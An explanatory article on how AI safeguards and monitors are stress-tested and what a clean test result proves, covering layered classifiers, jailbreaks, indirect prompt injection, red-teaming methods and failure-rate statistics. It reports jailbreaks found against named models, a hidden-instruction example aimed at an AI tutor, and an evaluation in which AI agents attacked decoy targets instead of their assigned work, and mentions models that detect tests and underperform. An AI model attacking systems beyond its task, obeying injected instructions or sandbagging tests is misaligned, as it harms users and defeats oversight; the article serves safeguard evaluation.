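# Stress-testing AI safeguards and monitoring deployed models: what passing a test does and does not guarantee

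## What do "safeguard", "stress test", "monitoring" and "passing" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text or code. In many products it also opens web pages, runs commands and edits files. The knowledge that lets a model help a hospital secure its network would also help someone break into that network, so the companies that sell access to these models add safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Before release, the company and sometimes outside specialists run stress tests, which are deliberate attempts to make the safeguards fail. Red-teaming is stress-testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Monitoring means that, after release, the company watches how people use the model and looks for failures that the tests missed.

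Stress-testing and monitoring often find no problems, and the company may then say that the model passed. People use "passed" to make at least three claims of very different strength. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about the safeguards between a harmful request and a harmful answer, and about what counts as a failure.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone with little skill asks an AI assistant for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer whose system would handle such a request roughly like this:

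1. The person needs an account, and the developer ties accounts to verified identities. This does little against a first offence. It matters later, when a banned user tries to come back under a new name.
2. An input classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, runs on every request. If the ransomware request lands on the harmful side, the classifier rejects it on the spot and logs the incident.
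3. A request that gets through reaches the assistant itself, which the developer has trained to refuse this sort of help.
4. If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier checks the request and the answer together and can block the answer before the user sees it. Some requests look innocent until one sees what they produce.
5. The log remains. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases a human reviewer goes through the incidents and reports the user to the authorities.

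The account check, the two classifiers and the trained refusal are safeguards in the plain sense, since each can keep this answer from this user. Reviewing the log is monitoring. It can't stop an answer that has already reached the user, and its value depends on what the developer does next. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe adds newly found attacks to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours.

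Safeguards and monitoring overlap, although stopping a harmful answer is different from finding out that one got through. The classifier that blocks a request also writes the log that reviewers use later. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, distinguishes access safeguards (which keep attackers out), system safeguards (which keep attackers who get in from obtaining harmful output) and maintenance safeguards (which keep the other two effective over time). Log review that leads to repairs would presumably fall under maintenance.

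Real systems follow the same outline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from the company that makes Claude, describes classifiers that act during a conversation and mechanisms that search past use for patterns of misuse. In a newer design, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that uses very little computation. The probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier.

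Layers help because an attack has to get past all of them. If three layers each let through one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would let through one in a thousand. That figure is optimistic because attackers have reason to look for inputs that all three layers miss.

Layered safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes for a test prompt: the input filter blocks it, the model refuses, the output filter blocks the answer, or the user gets an answer. In one configuration, the input filter, Jev, blocked 517 prompts from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The model never received those prompts, so the result doesn't show whether it would have refused them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports that developers test safeguards individually to find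 the weak component and together to see how the system would behave in real use.

Jev also blocked 24 harmless prompts, and the model refused three more on its own. These are false positives, and some developers deliberately accept them. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, a "safety margin" that it made larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

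### Attacks, attackers and what counts as a failure

A school installs an AI homework tutor that its supplier has trained to give hints but never final answers. If a pupil finds a wording that makes the tutor give the answer to question 7, the pupil has found a jailbreak, an input that gets past a model's safeguards. If the same wording works for every question in every subject, the jailbreak is universal.

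Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak vary in strictness. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, automatic or trivial for a human, that turns any question into an input that draws the response an unrestricted model would have given. Anthropic requires only that one prompt unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours. A method that works across a whole subject but yields somewhat degraded answers would meet Anthropic's definition but not the stricter one, so the meaning of a developer's report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition used.

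If the tutor can also open web pages, the owner of one page might hide a line in it telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of calculator. A pupil who asks about fractions would then get an advertisement. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads to turn it against its user's wishes. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls this form "indirect" prompt injection and attributes it to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel. The user is the victim of this attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak.

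A threat model is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. For the tutor, the attacker might be a bored fifteen-year-old with an ordinary account and one free evening, or a business that sells answer keys and can pay programmers for months. A safeguard that stops the pupil could easily fail against the business. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice attacker with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

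The AI Security Institute advises developers to start by writing down what their safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers and assumptions they have in mind. The events after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 show why. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic replied it was not a real one. Amazon researchers then reported a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of that report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both for all users.

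It is unclear whether the Amazon finding was a failure. Anthropic argued that the technique had only intruded into the safety margin, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, and the comparison rests on its own testing, although it says it reviewed the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon. After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block. The list classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as low-risk, which fits Anthropic's account, but it also includes exploit development among the things to block, which fits less well. Publishing the list before launch would probably have shortened the argument.

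### Failures without an attacker

In every failure described so far, someone other than the model was to blame. Developers call this kind of risk misuse. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer system because that looks like the quickest way to finish a task. Developers call this misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines misuse by the presence of "threat actors", people who use a model's capabilities to cause harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for the company's model GPT-6 Astra, also treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate pathways to harm that each need their own protections.

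Testers check for misalignment by building a situation with a tempting shortcut and seeing whether the model takes it, without anyone playing the attacker. OpenAI ran such a test after AI agents, models working through a task with software tools, compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Using the hardest tasks from that evaluation, it set up decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure and recorded whether a model went after them instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds that both figures describe behaviour under test conditions, without the released product's cyber safeguards.

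Monitoring is used for both kinds of failure, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the same detection methods apply to each. In the released Astra, classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and can halt a task that looks unauthorised, so the monitor is also a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as a further layer of protection against misaligned behaviour "that is detected", and a monitor can stop only the behaviour it flags.

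### Three meanings of "it passed"

Someone who says that a model's safeguards passed may be reporting a clean result, meaning that testers tried certain inputs and found no failure. They may be claiming a limit, meaning that failures are rarer than a stated rate or that a stated attacker would need more than a stated amount of effort to cause one. Or they may be claiming absence, meaning that there are no failures to find.

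The finding that Astra made zero attempts on the decoys describes what a search had found up to then. So does Anthropic's statement of 30 June 2026 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that researchers were still looking. Both would remain true if someone found a failure the next day.

A claim about a limit needs a number and a description of what the number refers to. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 4.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded in one test, and the 99% concerns a single technique, so without further evidence neither number can be assumed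 to hold for future attacks. Even a test with no failures establishes only an upper bound on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. The upper bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence.

The other way to state a limit is by how much effort an attacker needs. Clymer and colleagues have red-teamers try to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered, and plot how many each person has managed against the hours spent. A claim about effort can be true even if a jailbreak exists and the developer knows it does, as long as finding it takes longer than the attacker in the threat model would be willing to spend.

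Developers have good reason not to claim that a model has no jailbreaks. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to them. But readers may easily take "no universal jailbreak discovered" to mean that none exists, when the company has reported only that a search found none.

### Why one failure outweighs many clean trials

A single reproduced failure refutes the claim that no failure exists. It has to be reproduced because a lone report may rest on a grading mistake, or on behaviour that the developer never meant to block. The same failure does not refute a claim that the failure rate is under 1%, since such a rate allows for some failures. It may refute a developer's claim that finding a failure takes weeks, if someone found this one in an afternoon.

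Clean trials cannot prove that a safeguard has no flaws. In the classic statement of this point, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 million billion, at 20 microseconds each would take more than 11,000 years. Testers can therefore only sample, and a sample may miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) contrasts mathematicians, who all accept that one counter-example refutes a conjecture, with programmers, who excuse a failure as a very special case.

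*Software Engineering Techniques*, the report of a 1969 NATO conference in Rome edited by Buxton and Randell (1970), records a shorter version of Dijkstra's remark as a reply to the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who held that a number of well-chosen test cases would be enough. Perlis's view is partly right when the set of inputs is small or regular. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's line, points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying every one does prove it correct, and that even with infinitely many, tests prove the absence of bugs for the inputs tested.

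Neither exception helps much with language models. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^80 different sequences, and real prompts run to thousands of words. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses an input four times may answer it on the fifth, and one successful trial does not guarantee the same result even for the same input. Attackers also look for inputs that defeat a safeguard, whereas nobody using the multiplier was looking for numbers that would make it fail. The rare inputs that a sample is most likely to miss are therefore the ones an attacker is most likely to send.

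Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box, but that is far harder with a neural network than with a multiplier. Clymer and colleagues instead build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their case claims that expected harm stays below a set threshold, not that no jailbreak exists. It assumes that the red-teamers are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and that the developer corrects the system within a set time, a month in their example, once risk starts to rise. A jailbreak discovered after release would not by itself refute the argument, but the argument would be much weaker if novices could find one with far less effort than the red team needed, or if the developer took three months to respond.

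## How is a safeguard stress-tested?

Before a company can report that 4% of attacks succeeded, someone has to choose which requests to test, who the attackers are, how long they get, and which answers count as harmful. The AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that developers make and record such choices in five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence about how well they work, plans when to test them again, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

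### One requirement, five steps

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant, and its usage policy forbids customers to pose as a bank to collect people's passwords. The company turns this rule into a requirement on its safeguards, as AISI suggests, and specifies the attacker. The safeguards must prevent a lone fraudster with an ordinary paid account, no programming skills and one working week from getting a convincing fake bank message. Unlike the original rule, which governed customers' behavior, this requirement can be tested on the assistant, and it fails if such a fraudster gets the message within the week.

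Next, the company lists its safeguards. It ties each account to a phone number, has trained the assistant to refuse, checks every draft with an output classifier, and retrains that classifier each week on newly reported attacks. While making the list, the company finds that nobody has checked whether the classifier works on messages in Polish. AISI excludes protections against model theft from this step and accepts that a company may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved.

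To gather evidence, the company sends the assistant a fixed list of 200 requests for fake bank messages, and the assistant refuses them all. A program that repeatedly rewords the requests gets six of them answered. Two fraud investigators from an outside firm then attack for a week through ordinary accounts and find a method that works for nearly every bank they name. A lone fraudster might have needed longer than two professionals, but the company can't assume that, so it treats the requirement as unmet. It retrains the classifier, and a second week of attacks produces no working method.

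That result will become outdated, so the company plans to repeat all three tests every month, and immediately if it changes the model or someone publishes a new jailbreak. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Repeating old attacks shows only that known weaknesses are still fixed, so the new rounds are needed to look for others.

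The company now has to decide whether the evidence and the plan together satisfy the requirement. AISI recommends that it write down its argument that they do, ask outsiders to criticise it, and ideally publish it, with redactions if necessary. A safety case is one form this argument can take. How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards in that field are effective, and the same is presumably true of safeguards against fake bank messages.

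### Five kinds of test

The investigators found what the fixed list missed because the two tests simulate different attackers. A fixed list simulates someone who asks once and gives up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that every method of evaluating misuse builds in assumptions about the attacker, and that these assumptions limit what its results can show.

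| Kind of test | What it can find | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Failures on known requests; changes between versions | Low, since a program can rerun it | Any attack that isn't on the list |
| Automated search | Odd wordings that people wouldn't think to try | Computing time, sometimes a great deal | Attacks outside the program's repertoire; answers that its scorer misjudges |
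| Expert red-teaming | New methods, including attacks that take many steps | Weeks of scarce specialists' time | Whatever a few people don't think of or don't get to |
| Public bounty | Ideas from many people with different backgrounds | Prizes, and staff to sort the reports | Attacks that finders would rather keep or sell |
| Outside evaluators | Mistakes that the developer and its own testers share | Fees or staff time; access to confidential systems | Whatever the agreed access and schedule don't reach |

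Outside evaluators may use any of the other methods, but the table includes them because the results depend partly on who does the testing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, since the two groups might otherwise share blind spots.

Fixed sets of examples are most useful for testing a single component. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of models from July, reports that the system monitoring conversations flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult set, but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. However, a fixed set doesn't adapt to the monitor, while a real attacker whose message is blocked will write another. The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of back-and-forth between experts and the model a key element of red-teaming.

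Automated search can imitate some of that persistence. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That is about as much computing as 1,000 A100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020, can do in a month. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether an attacker could use the model for real work. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI added protections, it succeeded on none.

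The 0% result covers one attack, and people found others. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June 2026 and tested for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 and in every round found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Some of them let the model work through long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that AISI reported. It doesn't say when AISI's rounds took place relative to its own automated search, so some of these jailbreaks may predate the last repairs. Still, AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones, despite the automated search and the outside testing.

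Finding jailbreaks doesn't always take a large budget. The AI Frontiers article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one of its writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. The other two models apparently resisted these techniques better.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) mentions that bounties can bring in attacks that are already circulating. A bounty is harder to interpret when nobody claims the prize, because the company doesn't know how many people tried or for how long.

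### Choices that decide what a result means

The two fraud investigators worked through ordinary accounts. If the company had shown them the classifier's verdict on every draft, they might have succeeded on Monday. AISI had that kind of help with GPT-5.6. It could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time. Real attackers see none of this, so "within hours" probably underestimates how long an equally skilled outsider would need.

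*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that giving testers such advantages compensates for the much greater effort a real attacker might make, and Clymer and colleagues want a red team at least as well equipped as the attackers it represents. Extra access makes a pass more convincing, but it also makes a failure somewhat less alarming, because the access may have contributed to it.

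The time budget matters in a similar way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of models' hacking abilities in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the test gave only a lower bound on what the models could do. Likewise, if a red team is still finding new attacks on its last day, its findings are only a lower bound on what attackers could find. But OpenAI notes that too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. A jailbreak that took a professional team a year is little evidence of what a fraudster could do in a week.

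Testers also have to decide what counts as a harmful success, such as whether to count a fake bank message that names no bank and misspells "password". In one comparison, AISI counted how often a model complied with harmful requests, but cautioned that compliance may not indicate risk because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. OpenAI's CyberGym test counted completed tasks, which is a stricter measure of useful help but covers only work that resembles the tasks in the set.

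The answers then have to be scored. People can judge a few hundred carefully, but a search that produces millions needs an automatic grader, which also makes mistakes. OpenAI scores one of its jailbreak tests by the worst outcome over many attacks, and it notes that when the attacker gets many tries, the grader has to be as robust as the model. Suppose a grader wrongly marks one harmless answer in 200 as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. Over 100 harmless answers to attacks on the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

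A scorer can also give credit for work that the model never did. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR was testing ability, but an attack on a safeguard can earn false credit in the same way.

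### Success rates, expert hours and false positives

Testers calculate the attack success rate in two main ways, which can give very different results. Suppose they try 200 harmful requests 50 times each, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1%. The success rate after k attempts, with k = 50 here, is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. That share is also 1% if all 100 successes came from two requests that worked every time, but 50% if each came from a different request. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 40% with p = 1%.

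When an attacker can keep trying, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The business magazine Raconteur reports that AISI's evaluations of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4% per attempt, assuming each attempt produced at most one, yet all 22 models were vulnerable.

Testers can measure the effort an attack takes by counting the hours from its start until an expert finds a universal jailbreak. If the experts give up after 40 hours, the result still shows that these experts would have needed more than 40. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cautions that researchers don't yet know well how to estimate overall risk from the difficulty of an attack.

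Suppose the company with the writing assistant replaces its classifier with a filter that blocks everything. The attack success rate is zero however many times an attacker tries, and experts could work for years without finding a jailbreak. The filter gets a perfect score on both measures, but the assistant is useless because the filter also blocks every legitimate request.

The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests in the test that the safeguard blocks, reveals the problem. For this filter it is 100%. The test set also needs to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a classifier that never blocks a cake recipe might still block a bank's genuine payment reminders or the sample scam that a security trainer wants to show to new staff.

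OpenAI's biology figures show why both kinds of number are necessary. They cover the models' own refusals, without the classifiers around them. On the most severe requests, the older GPT-5.4 avoided unsafe answers 96.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%. But GPT-5.4 needlessly refused 30.4% of the harmless requests in the test, and Sol only 1.1%. Many developers would accept slightly more unsafe answers in exchange for far fewer needless refusals, especially with further safeguards behind the model, but readers who saw only the first pair of numbers would think that safety had got worse. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improves on Sol in both measures.

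### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so how long each one took to develop is more informative than whether one exists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 compares two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to develop an attack that worked on 98% of requests to the earlier model, and more than seven hours to develop one that worked on 89% of requests to the later model. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects a novice would need far longer.

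Part of the increase reflects what attackers already knew. The expert used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new and complex attack against the later one. If someone publishes an attack like that before the developer fixes the system, the next person may need only minutes. The number of expert hours therefore depends on both the safeguard and what is publicly known, so it can fall overnight without any change to the model.

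The progress was also uneven. In one model, AISI's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for a different category of harmful request. A developer that reports only its biology figure may therefore be reporting its best one. Two recent models from different providers differed more than tenfold in the time needed for the same category. A well-defended model that users could reach only through its developer took five hours to jailbreak, while an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, took 20 minutes. Whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off separate monitors, and the developer can't repair copies that people already have.

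AISI found almost no relationship between models' capability, measured by their scores on a difficult science test, and their robustness in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

AISI has not updated these figures, but its work in 2026 gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. In February it introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A few months later, it found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. Those jailbreaks concerned cybersecurity, and AISI had privileged access, so they don't show that the seven-hour figure for biology has fallen.

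### What a test report should disclose

Much of this is invisible in a headline number. In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI asks them to state which of three claims a test should support, because each one calls for a different set-up:

- **Capability.** The claim is that a system can do a certain kind of task. Evaluators should give it the strongest realistic help, including a good scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps).
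- **Safeguard performance.** The claim is that the safeguards hold against a stated attacker. Evaluators should mount the strongest credible attack within that attacker's budget, including any custom scaffold the attacker might build, as AISI's testers did when they attacked GPT-5.5.
- **Comparison.** The claim is that one system does better than another. Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared scaffold or a fixed set that they choose in advance.

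A standard scaffold makes for a fair comparison, but an attacker doesn't have to use it. If a safeguard holds up in such a test, the result shows only that it resists simpler attacks.

OpenAI wants reports to describe the claim, the tasks, the exact system (with its settings, tools, scaffold and safeguards), and how the evaluators tried to draw out the behaviour. Reports should also give the number of attempts, the time and money spent and, where relevant, the expected cost per success. A low success rate may not be reassuring if each attempt costs a few cents. Evaluators should also explain how they checked for problems that distort scores, such as faulty tasks, test answers in the model's training data, or a model that detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

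These requests are sensible, although they come from a company whose products the evaluators test. The list omits false positives, so a report on the filter that blocks everything could satisfy it. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. OpenAI's own account of AISI's work on GPT-5.6 doesn't fully follow OpenAI's list. It describes the testers' access in detail, but describes their effort only as "within hours" and doesn't give the number of testers, attempts or jailbreaks.

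## If a test finds no failures, how rare must failures be?

The number of attempts in a test determines which failure rates a clean result can rule out. Suppose a developer picks 520 harmful requests at random from a much larger collection, sends each one to its model once, and gets 520 refusals. (AdvBench, the list of requests in the Jev experiments, is the same size.) The model might refuse everything in the collection. But a model that answered one request in 1,000 would still refuse all 520 in 59% of such tests, so the result gives little reason to doubt that rate. It is strong evidence against a failure rate of 5%, because a model that failed that often would refuse all 520 less than once in 100 billion tests.

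### The upper bound after a clean test

An upper bound on the failure rate depends on how unlikely a clean result must be at a given rate before that rate is ruled out. The usual threshold is a 5% chance, which gives a bound with 95% confidence.

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of requests. The model passes a single request with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for another, it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound:

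p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 520 the result is 0.57%, or about one request in 174.

The bound is roughly 3/n, which you can work out without a calculator. This works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications so far, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. With 520 prompts the rule gives 0.58%, which is close enough. With 10 it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

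| Clean prompts | Upper bound on the failure rate (95%) | Failures this allows in a billion similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 30 million |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The last column counts only requests like those in the test, and most people who use an AI model never ask for anything harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a service that handles a billion requests a day gets 100,000 harmful ones. If a test with 10,000 harmful prompts found no failures, up to 30 of those 100,000 requests could still succeed each day. That is far fewer than 300,000, but it may still be too many if each success could help someone hurt many people.

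A bound of 0.57% means that a model with any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this clean result. It doesn't mean that the failure rate is probably near 0.57%, or that there is a 95% chance that it is lower. Calculating how probable a given rate is after the test also requires an assumption about how plausible it was before the test.

This matters when someone uses the bound to make a further decision. A model with 520 clean prompts has a bound 19 times as high as a model with 10,000, yet the tests contain no evidence that it is worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events nobody has observed yet, warns that upper bounds meant to be cautious can backfire in this way, and recommends stating prior beliefs openly. It also points out that different ways of assuming no prior knowledge can give conflicting answers.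 For 520 clean prompts, two standard choices (a uniform prior and a Jeffreys prior) put the average failure rate at 0.19% and 0.10%, and neither number is obviously right.

### What repetition does to a small chance

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt and k is the number of attempts.

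The upper bound uses the same expression, (1 − p)^n, so a clean test can't rule out a failure rate at which an attacker who repeats the test would very likely break the safeguard. If the true rate equals the bound after 520 clean prompts, an attacker who makes 520 similar attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and about 120 attempts are enough for an even chance.

Developers often send each test prompt only once, so they can miss failures that appear when the same prompt is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing its likeliest next word, and then 10,000 answers per request with the usual random choice of words. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6%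 of the requests in the single-answer test, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% share as Llama-3.1-8B in the single-answer test, but its share over 10,000 tries was ten points lower.

An automatic grader scored all of these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 tries per request it would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. The grader can't have made errors at that rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers, or the model's figure would have been much higher than 17.9%. If the grader is about as reliable on the other models' answers, false alarms account for at most a modest part of Llama's 74%. That similar reliability is an assumption, though, and the paper lists the grader as a possible source of error.

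Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker if the model always refuses it. The formula applies only when each attempt has an independent chance of succeeding, because the model chooses words at random or the attacker varies the wording.

### How far a clean result should move belief

The upper bound shows which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. A developer that suspects the rate is either acceptable or twice the acceptable rate may also want to know how much 520 clean prompts should change its mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) answers this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the higher rate is true divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly a clean result favours the lower rate.

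A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 0.999^520, or 59.4%, chance of refusing all 520 prompts, and one that fails on 0.05% has a 0.9995^520, or 77.1%, chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, and multiplying the developer's earlier odds on the 0.1% rate by this ratio gives its odds after the test. If it thought the two rates equally likely, its odds on the 0.1% rate fall from 1 to 1 to 0.77 to 1, a probability of about 44%, so it should be almost as unsure as it was before the test.

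The same test is much more informative about common failures:

| Rates compared | Chance of 520 clean prompts at the worse rate | Likelihood ratio | Even odds on the worse rate fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

If the worse rate is 1%, the developer should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing none is strong evidence against that rate. If it is 0.01%, the developer should expect no failures at either rate, so seeing none is weak evidence. To cut the odds on the worse rate to a tenth of what they were, a developer needs 458 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that clean results are strong evidence about common failures and weak evidence about rare ones, and she objects to the view that safety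 benchmarks are close to worthless.

How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. Someone who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, should want a ratio of 0.01 before releasing it. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the worse rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an example of a practical limit. With that many prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds on the worse rate if that rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, she thinks developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular kind of harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

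The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Raconteur reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, an average of about 82,000 per model, and the attempts probably weren't all independent.

Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author, so it may not have had any outside review. Its mathematics is elementary, as she acknowledges, and the figures above hold up when recalculated. An early version rounded a few sample sizes down instead of up, but a later one corrects them. One of its main claims is easy to misunderstand. Kaur argues that when failures are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Her example compares rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, where the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The arithmetic is right, but both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail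 about five times in 520 prompts. Kaur mentions this in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. In a test of this size, a clean result outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

Kaur extends the calculation to red-teaming, where the main danger is miscounting the trials. If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the messages depend on one another, so they count as one trial, not 100. A second trial would require another expert to start from scratch.

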